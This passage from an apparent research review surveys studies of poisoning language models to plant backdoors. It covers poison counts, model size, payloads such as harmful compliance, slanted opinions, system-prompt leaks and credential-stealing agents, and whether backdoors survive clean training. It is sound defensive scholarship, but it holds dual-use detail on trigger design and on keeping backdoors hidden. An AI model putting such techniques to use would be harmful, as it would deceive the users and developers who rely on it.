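With no poison, 0.86^β is 1 and the success rate is 0.86/n, which is almost zero. Each extra poisoned sample multiplies the exponent by 0.86 and brings it closer to zero. Since any number to the power of zero is 1, the success rate climbs towards 0.86. Solving for β gives the number of poisoned samples needed for a chosen success rate:

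$$\beta = \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{\ln n}{\ln(0.86/\text{ASR})}\right)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

For a 50% success rate, ln(0.86/0.5) is about 0.542, and ln(1/0.86) is about 0.151. With n = 1,000, ln n is 6.91. Dividing by 0.542 gives 12.7, whose logarithm is 2.54, and dividing that by 0.151 gives about 17 poisoned samples. With n = 100,000, ln n is 11.51, and the same steps give about 20. The number of poisoned samples needed rises by a fifth when the dataset grows a hundredfold, so the poisoning rate falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. If success depended on the rate, the larger dataset would have needed about 1,700 poisoned samples.

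The formula contains the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows very slowly. Squaring the size of the dataset doubles ln n, which adds ln 2 / 0.151, or between four and five poisoned samples, whatever the original size.

Using this curve for prediction would be a mistake, and Souly and colleagues warn against relying on it. Many different functions fit the measurements about equally well over the range they tested. Adding or removing a few data points can produce a different equation, and so can changing the list of operations that the program may use. Souly and colleagues also required the chosen equation to include all the quantities of interest, which may be part of the reason n appears in it.

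Some checks on the numbers support the warning. The Llama curve can never exceed 86%, but one of the paper's Llama models, with 100 poisoned samples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. The formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo is (2/n)^(0.9^β), which puts 80% success at about 32 poisoned samples for n = 1,000, well below the 50 to 90 observed. Rounding could explain the gap, since replacing 0.9 with 0.94 raises the estimate to 54. The Pythia formula does not include n and reaches 90% at β = 4, which makes sense only if β there counts fully poisoned batches. The overall shape still holds, with success rising steeply over a few dozen poisoned samples and depending very weakly on n.

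Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found the same pattern with a different backdoor in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They fine-tuned models to reply with a single word of agreement when a harmful request contained a trigger. Above roughly 50 poisoned samples, the models gave that reply nearly every time. This threshold barely changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 samples, or between models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

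Neither of these harmful-request experiments tests how much a developer's own safety data, which would contain many more refusals, would help. Both included only as many refusals as poisoned samples, and the extra data consisted of ordinary instructions. These have little to do with whether the model should refuse, so they would probably dilute the poison only weakly.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

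The Chinchilla series does not show how much of the result comes from larger models learning faster. Several researchers have held the data fixed and changed only the model.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports an early test in which 100 poisoned samples were meant to make models of 770 million to 11 billion weights misjudge whether a text is positive or negative. The model with 3 billion weights made the planted mistake more than twice as often as the smallest one. But in a second experiment, where the poison was meant to cause useless output, the largest model was the least affected.

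Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) thought this too little evidence, and in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* they fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Every dataset had 5,000 samples, of which 0.5% to 2%, or 25 to 100 samples, were harmful. The harmful samples were of three kinds: answers to harmful questions, hostile opinions about one politician, and examples meant to plant a backdoor that would insert a security flaw into code when the prompt gave a particular year. Because the total was fixed, the share and number of harmful samples always rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, though it does test the effect of model size.

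They scored each model from 0 to 1 for how much of the bad behaviour it had learned, then regressed the score on the logarithm of the number of weights. After five passes through the data, the coefficient was 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for biased opinions and 0.024 for the code backdoor. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 higher, respectively. Chance is unlikely to explain the results for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and biased opinions (p = 0.022), but it could plausibly explain the result for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). Only the code backdoor had a trigger, so the study is at most suggestive evidence that larger models learn triggered backdoors more readily.

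Google's Gemma 2 family was the one exception, as its larger versions seemed to learn less of the harmful behaviour. Without Gemma 2, the trend is significant for all three datasets, but leaving out the only exception is a weak way to strengthen a trend. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 may be the odd one, since it was more vulnerable than other models of its size. They found no sign that the effect of model size depends on the poisoning rate, but they tested no rates below 0.5%, which is about 140 to 3,100 times the rates at which 250 documents were enough in pretraining.

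Hu and colleagues found the clearest effect of model size on a backdoor. They trained command-line agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poison. With the company-path trigger, Pass@32 after all stages of training was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%. The number and share of poisoned samples were the same each time, so only model size can explain the rise. Results varied widely across the three seeds, and the ranges for the smallest model (0.5% to 30.6%) and the middle one (24.4% to 83.5%) overlapped. Hu and colleagues suggest that bigger models are better at keeping a rare association through the later stages of training. Whether the trend continues far beyond 4 billion weights is unknown, and they call this the most important open question.

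If larger models do learn poison more readily, that would help explain why Souly and colleagues saw no dilution across their series. They suggest that a larger model may need slightly less poison and a larger corpus slightly more, so the two effects could offset each other.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence supports the claim that the number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant for a given behaviour and training recipe, but not that 250 documents can poison any model with any behaviour. In its own summary, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

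Payloads that are harder to learn seem to need much more poison. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent with 4 billion weights to carry out the user's request and, when the date met a certain condition, also run a hidden command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. They assume an attacker who publishes the finished model and so has full pipeline control, but they planted the backdoor by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a mix of clean and poisoned data, so their counts are relevant to partial poisoning too. Over 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned samples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted a backdoor as installed when its success rate reached 90%.

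No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples installed the backdoor, even when the poison made up almost half of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more commonly succeeded. The clean samples were the same kind of conversation as the poisoned ones, but with an earlier date and without the extra command, so this test fills part of the gap left by the harmful-request experiments. Adding more of these clean samples did not stop the backdoor, although their number varied only fourfold.

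Pallakonda and colleagues argue that the share of poison is a poor predictor because success does not rise steadily with it. The backdoor was installed in 22 of 48 runs with 25% to 35% poison, but in only 6 of 17 runs with 35% to 45%. This is weak evidence on its own, because the dip is small and success otherwise rises with the share. None of the 18 runs below 15% succeeded, and 21 of the 24 above 55% did. The floor of 750 is better evidence. In the middle of the range, even the number of samples did not determine the outcome. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean samples, differing only in their random seed, ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

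The pretraining results support the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues tested 250 poisoned documents with five combinations of model and trigger, using models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and the payload never appeared after the later training stages. Their documents were only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them held an eighth as many tokens as the same number of Souly and colleagues' documents. But with 2,500 of them, slightly more text than the 420,000 tokens that were enough to produce gibberish, the payload appeared on just 1.4% of prompts in the largest model and on 0.1% or fewer in three runs with smaller models.

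Their runs with 50,000 poisoned documents show how uncertain these numbers still are. With the rare-string trigger, the payload appeared on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each model had a different corpus size, and each figure comes from one seed. Because results vary so much between seeds, nobody can tell whether corpus size, model size or chance caused the differences.

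| Study | Training and payload | Size of the training data | Poison count needed | Test of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion weights; gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 documents | Perplexity rises by more than 50 |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, Llama with 8 billion weights; compliance with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | About 17 to 20 (fitted) | Payload on half of triggered inputs |
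| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo; answers in German | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | 50 to 90 | Payload on more than 80% |
| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 1 to 8 billion weights; one word of agreement | 1,000 to 10,000 samples | About 50 | Payload on nearly all triggered inputs |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 4 billion weights; hidden extra command | 795 to 3,181 clean samples | None below 750, common from about 1,000 | Payload on at least 90% |
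| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining and later stages, 0.6 to 4 billion weights; remote command | 15 to 100 billion tokens | More than 250 documents | Payload in any of 32 attempts |

The table's rows differ in trigger, recipe and test of success as well as payload, so the table can't show that the payload alone causes the differences in results. Bowen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning GPT models through OpenAI's service, with the same settings and the same number of poisoned samples for each payload. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned the biased opinions almost completely. Most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor at all, and only GPT-4o mini learned it moderately, at the highest poisoning rate. However, the biased opinions had no trigger, so the code backdoor was harder to learn because of its trigger as well as its payload.

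The experiments are also limited in scale. The largest corpus Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens, while OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra, about forty times as many. Their largest corpus was bigger than their smallest by about the same factor. The amount of text per weight is further from current practice than the model size is. The Olmo team trained its 7-billion-weight model on almost 850 tokens per weight, compared with 10 to 40 in these experiments. It would take far more clean text to find out whether dilution eventually weakens the poison. The trend so far gives no reason to expect this, but that is an extrapolation.

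The 72 models were also base models. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish at the end of pretraining, without the later stages that a commercial developer would add. They therefore found that 250 poisoned documents were needed to plant the backdoor, but not how many would be needed for it to reach users.

The number of poisoned samples can also understate the risk, because success depends on which samples the attacker uses. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only the choice of poisoned samples, keeping their number, the model, the clean data, the trigger and the payload fixed. In three tests on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, success ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments choose poisoned samples at random, so their thresholds describe an average attacker. A careful attacker may need fewer samples, so a developer shouldn't assume that 100 poisoned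 documents are safe because an attack with 100 failed in an experiment.

The share of poison still matters for keeping a backdoor hidden. When clean samples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored agents that Pallakonda and colleagues produced ran the hidden command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned samples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. With the fewest clean samples, the typical backdoored agent ran the command on 94% of ordinary requests, which any routine test would reveal. An attacker who supplies the whole fine-tuning set therefore has to include enough clean data to teach the model to behave normally without the trigger. An attacker who poisons web text doesn't have this problem, because the developer supplies the clean data, and a bigger corpus gives the model more practice at behaving normally.

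## What behaviour a few poisoned fine-tuning samples can plant

An attacker who can submit complete supervised fine-tuning samples can write the behaviour she wants directly into the answers. Researchers have used such samples to plant slanted opinions, compliance with harmful requests, leaks of confidential text and unrequested actions. There is good evidence for opinions and harmful requests, but much less for insecure code and unrequested actions.

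### Biased opinions

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attack on how a model judges texts. The researchers fine-tuned T5, an open model from Google, on about 5,000 samples from ten datasets that ask whether a text is favourable or abusive. They added 100 poisoned samples to five of the datasets. Each poisoned sample was a hostile text that mentioned a certain film character and was labelled favourable. They then tested the model on thirteen classification tasks that were not in the training data. The version with 3 billion weights labelled 92.8% of hostile texts as favourable if they mentioned the character, and its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

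Clean-label poison was weaker here too. With correct labels, 100 poisoned samples reached a success rate of 55.6%, and 400 reached 77.6%.

Poisoned samples also did more damage when they were spread over more tasks. A second experiment used 756 of them to try to ruin the model's output on any task whenever the name appeared. When all the samples came from two training tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When the same number of samples was spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

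Poisoned samples can also slant a chatbot's opinions, which are harder to score than the labels and broken output in these tests. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights on the 52,000 instruction samples of the Alpaca dataset, after replacing some of them with ordinary requests about one topic, paired with answers slanted against it. With 520 poisoned samples, or 1%, the share of negative answers to 200 new requests rose from 0% to 44.5% for an American politician, from 6% to 72% for an AI company and from 10% to 32% for abortion. For the politician, 52 samples were enough to reach 40%.

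The 44.5% rate was about as high as the method could go. The slanted answers came from a stronger OpenAI model, and when Yan and colleagues explicitly told that model to be negative, it gave negative answers 44%, 76.5% and 34% of the time on the three topics. The poisoned model had become about as biased as the model that wrote those answers, which also explains why ten times as much poison added so little.

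On 218 general requests, the poisoned model's answers scored 5.0 out of 10 for quality, compared with 5.1 before the attack. On requests about the politician, quality fell from 7.3 to 5.3, a drop similar to the teacher's when it followed the instruction to be negative. Yan and colleagues read some of the answers themselves and found the bias hard to recognise without checking other sources.

Later studies have refined the design. *ToxScreen* (2026) also uses a famous person's name as the trigger, but adds matching requests about other subjects, paired with neutral answers, so that the model learns to be hostile only toward that person. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests both positive and negative bias. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model it attacked was already very positive, which leaves little room to measure a planted positive bias.

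### Answers the model should refuse

Souly and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests using samples that contained the harmful answers, which a content filter might catch. In November 2025, Tan and colleagues showed that samples with one-word replies can plant the same behaviour without the harmful text.

The test used 100 new harmful requests that the original models had refused. With more than about 50 poisoned samples, the Llama model with 1 billion weights gave harmful answers to around 80% of the triggered requests and to fewer than 15% of those without the trigger. Across the Llama models, 60% to 80% of triggered replies continued from the word of agreement to harmful content that was absent from the poisoned samples.

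One explanation is a finding by Qi and colleagues, summarised in a survey by Li and colleagues, that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, making a refusal likely there. Further into the reply, a safety-trained model is about as likely to produce harmful text as one without safety training. A model that has learned to open with agreement would therefore be past the point where its safety training has most effect.

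GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved differently. After about 50 poisoned samples, it nearly always gave the word of agreement and then stopped, and it almost never produced harmful content. Tan and colleagues credit this to stronger safety training. But every answer in the poisoned samples also ended after that one word, so GPT-3.5 may have just copied them more exactly, and the experiment doesn't establish which explanation is right.

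The fine-tuning also weakened refusals in general. It raised the share of harmful requests answered without the trigger from zero to as much as 15%. For GPT-3.5, that share was about 15% with 1,000 training samples and close to zero with 2,500, so more ordinary data reduced this side effect. Tan and colleagues also tried poison that contained no harmful requests. It took about 150 samples before the trigger reliably produced the word of agreement, and the small Llama model then answered only about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it.

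### Why preference data has needed more poison

An attacker is in a weaker position in preference tuning. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) assumed that the attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and ranks pairs of model-generated answers. She adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. To simulate this, they altered a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

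Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, was enough to corrupt the smaller reward model. It preferred the safer answer to a triggered prompt only 42.5% of the time, down from 73%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall. But the language model trained against this reward model stayed safe. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared in the finished model only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned.

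The tenfold difference comes from the second stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker supplies the answer and training makes each of its words more likely. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers and the attacker only influences their scores. If the model rarely writes a harmful answer, it rarely receives the high score the attacker has arranged for one. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the change. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that, because annotators often disagree, any training method that works must already tolerate many wrong rankings.

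The 5% threshold depends on how the model is trained and which topics the poison covers. With 3% poison, the attack still worked, though less strongly, when reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice. It also worked at 3% when all the poison concerned one harmful topic, but it then had little effect on other topics. Rando and Tramèr conclude from the two-pass result that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number the model sees, since 3% seen twice had a weaker effect than 5% seen once. This evidence is weak, because repeating prompts isn't the same as adding new ones and they tested only one dataset size.

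Rando and Tramèr found that supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not produce harmful answers on new topics, and they credited reinforcement learning with making the backdoor general. Their finding has not held up as a general rule. Tan and colleagues and Souly and colleagues have since obtained harmful answers to unseen requests with supervised fine-tuning alone. The difference may be due to the starting models, since Rando and Tramèr began with base models, while the later experiments began with chat models that already followed instructions well.

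The 5% figure also depends on the developer using a separate reward model and reusing the annotators' prompts in reinforcement learning. The Olmo team instead trained its reasoning models directly on pairs of answers. An attacker who supplied such pairs would write the preferred answers herself, which is closer to poisoning supervised training data, so she would probably need less poison than Rando and Tramèr's annotator.

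### Leaked prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation with its chatbot, and it may hold business information that users should not see. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model repeat its system prompt once the input reaches a certain length, whatever words it contains.

The poisoned samples contained ten system prompts, and the tests used different ones. With the trigger set at 64 tokens, the model revealed the whole prompt in 15% of attempts at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. It did nearly as well when the system prompt was a string of random characters, which it could not have memorised from earlier training. So the model had learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given, and a company that fine-tuned on the poisoned data would expose any secrets in its own system prompt,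 even though the attacker had never seen them.

The paper's best-known figure, 90 poisoned samples, comes from a simpler test, in which the backdoor made the model give news stories the wrong topic label. After training on 3,000 clean samples and 90 poisoned ones, the model gave the attacker's label to 91.4% of long inputs on average, with a spread of 8.5 points. A clean model gave that label, one of four, to a quarter of the inputs, so the attack changed the outcome for about 89% of the rest. Accuracy on shorter inputs barely changed. In the main tests, with 300 poisoned samples, it fell from 91.7% to 91.0% in one Gemma model.

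### Insecure code

In one test, Yan and colleagues tried to make a model add a line that prints a harmless message whenever it was asked for Python code. They checked for the line in the model's solutions to 164 programming problems. Li and colleagues report that the attack worked at very low poisoning rates.

A fixed, harmless line is a poor stand-in for insecure code, though, because the model can memorize it, whereas a real vulnerability has to fit the program the user asked for. Bowen and colleagues tried to plant a more realistic code backdoor, whose payload was a security flaw, and most of their GPT models did not learn it. Together, the two studies suggest that attackers can easily make a model add something to its code, but need more poison or better-chosen samples to make it add a suitable flaw.

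### Unwanted tool calls

Many chatbots can call tools, for example to send an email or search a database. The software around the model reads its output and carries out the call. Wen and colleagues used tool calls to build a second length-triggered backdoor, in which the model tries to email the conversation to the attacker once the conversation is long enough.

In 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens, the model tried this once. Between 500 and 700 tokens it did so in 37% of 46 conversations, and above 700 tokens it succeeded in 75% of 32. An attempt counted as a success if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, even if the call did not run. With only 32 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. Wen and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They do not report how many poisoned samples this test used, so the 75% can't be linked to the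 90 samples in the news test. Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-stealing agent, which had a comparable payload, needed at least 750 poisoned samples.

The planted behaviour can also be hidden in an agent's intermediate steps. Li and colleagues describe experiments by Yang and colleagues in which a poisoned agent called an untrusted service on the way to a correct final answer, so a user who checked only the answers would notice nothing. Li and colleagues also describe work by Boisvert and colleagues, who tampered with a very small fraction of the recorded agent runs used as training data. The poisoned agents performed better on ordinary tasks than before, so a developer could take this as a sign that training had gone well.

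### When the trigger is ordinary text

In several of these studies the trigger is a topic, a mood or the length of a conversation, which ordinary users supply themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to get a rare string into the model's input. Anyone who asks about the politician gets the slanted answer, and anyone who talks to the chatbot for long enough sets off the email. Li and colleagues describe a variant by Wang and colleagues in which the trigger is the language of the request, so that only people who write in German, for example, get biased or wrong answers.

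An attacker who uses a topic as the trigger wants ordinary users to set it off. Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that "targeted poisoning" would strictly be a better name for their attack than "backdoor". With a trigger such as tone, there is a real risk that the payload will also appear for people the attacker did not intend to reach.

Liu and colleagues (May 2026) rewrote 364 requests from the Alpaca data, 1% of the training set, in a strongly emotional tone and paired them with a fixed reply. The backdoored Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights then gave that reply to 99.55% of emotional requests and to none of 500 neutral ones. When they rewrote emotional requests to remove the emotion but keep the meaning, the success rate dropped to zero, so the models were not just reacting to text that another model had rewritten.

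Surface features that often accompany emotion also trigger the backdoor. Averaged over four models, adding emoji to neutral requests produced the reply 31% of the time. Adding emoji, capitals and repeated punctuation together raised this to 45%, and to 66% in the most sensitive model. A cheerful user who often uses emoji could therefore trigger a backdoor meant for angry users. This makes the backdoor harder to keep secret, because users the attacker didn't intend to target may see the payload and report it.

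Length triggers are also imprecise near their threshold. The model in the system-prompt test sometimes leaked when the input was four tokens too short. Wen and colleagues trace this to the way language models represent word order, which changes smoothly from one position to the next. In one test, they gave a backdoored model texts well under its 90-token threshold and changed the position numbers so that the tokens appeared further apart. Doubling the distances raised the share of texts given the attacker's label from 24% to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Shifting all the positions by the same amount had no effect. The model had learned to react to the distance between tokens, which in normal use depends on the length of the text.

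Wen and colleagues also tried a backdoor that required both a rare string and a minimum text length, which should prevent accidental activation. After simple training on a mixture of cases, the string alone began to set off the backdoor in texts that were too short. The model relied too much on the string because it was the clearer cue.

An ordinary-text trigger, unlike a rare string, also occurs in clean samples, which can weaken the backdoor. A normal dataset contains long inputs with correct answers, and probably some angry requests with polite replies. Wen and colleagues added 100 samples of this kind, which contradict the backdoor, to their training data. The success rate fell to 78% for a backdoor triggered by one exact length, but only to 95% for one triggered by any length above a threshold. If the set held the usual 300 poisoned samples, they still outnumbered the contradicting samples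 by three to one. In a dataset where long inputs are common, the contradicting samples could easily outnumber the poisoned ones. The near-constant counts from the previous section may therefore not apply to this kind of trigger.

### What the experiments leave out

| Study | Model | Training samples | Poisoned samples | Payload rate with the trigger | What judged the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
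| *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* | T5, 3 billion weights | About 5,000 | 100 | 92.8% | Known labels |
| Yan and colleagues | Llama, 7 billion | 52,000 | 52 | 40% | ChatGPT |
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, 7 and 13 billion | About 42,500 comparisons | About 2,100 | Not given as a rate | A reward model |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1 billion | 1,000 to 10,000 | About 50 | About 80% | GPT-4o |
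| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | 36,400 | 364 | 99.55% | Similarity to the target reply |
| Wen and colleagues | Small open models | About 3,000 | 90 | 91.4% | Known labels |

The training sets are small. The largest in the table has 52,000 samples, while the Olmo team used about 2.27 million for its smaller reasoning model. *AutoBackdoor* (2025), which plants biased recommendations and invented facts, mixes its poison with 1,000 clean samples. Fine-tuning sets of this size are realistic for a company that adapts an open model to its own needs, but not for a large developer's main training run.

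Some claims about clean behaviour are hard to check because the baseline scores are low. Liu and colleagues report clean accuracy on instruction following of 18.0% after the attack and 18.4% without poisoning. They count an answer as correct only if its wording is very similar to one reference answer, but an open-ended request has many good answers. If the test marks more than 80% of an unpoisoned model's answers wrong, it would probably miss moderate damage. Their classification results are better evidence, since accuracy was about 96% with and without the attack.

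The attacks Liu and colleagues used for comparison also look weak. With the same amount of poison, Llama 2 gave the target reply 99.55% of the time for the emotional trigger but only 1% of the time for a rare word inserted into the request. Other researchers have planted rare-word backdoors with far fewer samples, so the gap probably reflects the setup of that comparison more than any advantage of emotional triggers.

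Where no correct label exists, the researchers used other models as graders. Yan and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge whether an answer was negative about a topic, and Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether an answer was harmful. Rando and Tramèr scored harmfulness with a clean reward model that agreed with the human rankings only 73% of the time. Grading errors matter less when the same grader scores answers with and without the trigger and the difference is large. They matter more when the measured rate is small, such as the share of harmful answers without the trigger, because a few mistakes could account for much of the result.

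Most of the models tested have 13 billion weights or fewer, and results at that size may not carry over to larger ones. Li and colleagues describe work by He and colleagues, who poisoned training data in one or two languages and found that the trigger also worked in others. In GPT-4o, poisoning the data in one language was enough to make the backdoor work in dozens. This kind of transfer failed completely when Li and colleagues tested it on models with 1 to 4 billion weights, so a developer who checked only a small model would have missed the problem.

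## Does the backdoor survive later clean training?

After an attacker poisons pretraining text, the model still goes through later stages of training, usually on data the attacker didn't write. Souly and colleagues made base models produce gibberish with 250 poisoned documents, but this threatens users only if the behaviour survives those stages. A backdoor planted during fine-tuning has less clean training ahead of it, but it may still have to survive some, because companies often fine-tune a finished model again for their own purposes.

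Persistence is how much of a backdoor remains after further training on clean data. One way to express it is as a fraction:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{before}}}$$

S is how often the poisoned model shows the payload, and C is how often a model without poison shows it after the same training. R is 1 if the backdoor is intact and 0 if it is gone. Researchers can't always calculate R. For example, a base model will continue a harmful request with harmful text even without a trigger, so they can't test a trigger for harmful compliance until the model has learned to refuse. Many studies therefore report only the final success rate, which depends on both how well the model learned the backdoor and how well the backdoor lasted.

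### Which payloads lasted in chatbots

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test poisoning from pretraining through to a finished chatbot. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poisoned documents resembled chat transcripts but did not use the finished chatbot's format, since an outside attacker would not know it. Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safe answers, and then preference-tuned them on pairs of answers from the same sources. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both clean stages, compared with an unpoisoned model. This is a lenient standard, and it does not measure how much of the effect the clean stages removed.

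Three of the four payloads survived the later clean training. The gibberish backdoor lasted best. With the trigger present, the finished chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, and without it their output looked the same as a clean model's. The second payload made the model repeat the text of its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a hand-written request meant to persuade a clean model to reveal the same text. The backdoor leaked slightly less than the request in the smallest model, and more in models with over 1 billion weights.

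The third payload was a false or slanted belief, such as a preference for one printer brand over another, and it had no trigger. The team measured it by checking which of two opposite answers the model gave a higher probability. The poisoned models still leaned towards the attacker's answer after both clean stages.

Compliance with harmful requests did not survive the clean stages. A classifier found no consistent difference in safety between the poisoned and clean chatbots when the trigger was present. But the trigger still often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer in the first place. The models had seen only 5% of the text in a full training run, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study,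 backdoors did survive safety training, although its researchers planted them by direct fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for gibberish in tenfold steps. The backdoor clearly survived at 0.001%, but the effect was no longer clear at 0.0001%. For 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million tokens, a little over twice the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues later needed to plant gibberish in base models. The comparison is loose because the two teams wrote their poison differently, but it suggests that an attacker needs little extra poison for a gibberish backdoor to survive post-training.

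### How clean training weakens a backdoor

A short calculation shows when a step of clean training harms a backdoor. Let L_p be the loss on triggered inputs with the payload as the target, so a low L_p means a strong backdoor. Let g_p be its gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights would raise L_p fastest, and let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean data. One clean step with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg_c, which changes the backdoor's loss approximately as follows:

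$$L_p(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_p(\theta) - \eta \, g_c \cdot g_p$$

If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is near zero and the step has little effect on the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative, L_p rises and the backdoor weakens. From this, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, reason that a backdoor should be more likely to survive if it is stronger at the start and if its gradient is more compatible with that of the clean data. They compared versions of a model that differed in one of these factors while the other stayed roughly fixed, and backdoors survived better in the versions where that factor was higher.

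Clean web text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it should weaken a backdoor only slowly. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models in which the English-to-German backdoor worked almost every time and continued pretraining them on clean text for at least 1,700 batches. The success rate did fall slowly, and its speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One model's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

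In a separate run, Pythia trained on five batches of pure poison near the end of its pretraining schedule, then on clean text for the remaining thousand or so batches. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so it dropped about as much between the 10th and 100th clean batches as between the 100th and 1,000th. The learning rate was at its lowest in this run, which probably slowed the decay. Just after the poisoning, lookalikes of the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too, but they soon stopped doing so during clean training. Some clean training therefore makes a backdoor harder to find before it makes it much weaker.

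Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the backdoor more. Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with ordinary instructions. After 100,000 clean samples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, regardless of the amount of poison.

They also tried what they call simulated alignment. The backdoor made the model reply in German, so they wrote training examples that taught it to reply in English, even to questions in German. In two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, backdoored with 90 and 180 poisoned samples, 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but not to zero. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero, whether or not the team had first trained the model to follow instructions.

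These examples never contained the trigger, but they trained the model directly against the payload. A developer can do this only for a payload she expects. Every chatbot developer expects compliance with harmful requests and trains against it, which may be another reason why this payload did not survive in Zhang and colleagues' models. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result. Poisoning 2% of the supervised fine-tuning data gave a success rate above 90%. After clean preference tuning of a model with 1.7 billion weights, a separate reward model rated its answers about equally harmful with and without the trigger.

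Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and that earlier findings on the question are inconclusive.

Later training unrelated to the payload also weakens a backdoor, but less completely. Wen and colleagues' length-triggered backdoor still made the model leak its system prompt about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated news task. Zhan and colleagues studied software agents with a planted command that sends a user's credentials to the attacker. They assume the attacker has full pipeline control and supplies the whole starting model, but any developer might do the kind of clean training that follows. Supervised fine-tuning on successful software tasks cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model.

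Reinforcement learning on further software tasks then barely changed the backdoor behavior that remained. In Zhan and colleagues' main test, the rate went from 8% to 7% in one model, stayed at 20% in another and went from 7% to 8% in the third. In a second test, with the trigger placed early in the conversation, the rate rose from 6% to 12% in the largest model. Each figure comes from 100 prompts with one attempt each, so six extra successes could easily be chance, and the researchers say they don't know whether the increase would recur. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for solving ordinary tasks, so an agent that never sees the trigger during training is never penalized for how it would respond to it.

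Further training can also change a backdoor without erasing it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored agents on a second backdoor with a known trigger. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but in some of the other agents the old trigger set off the new payload.

### A planted command in a finished agent

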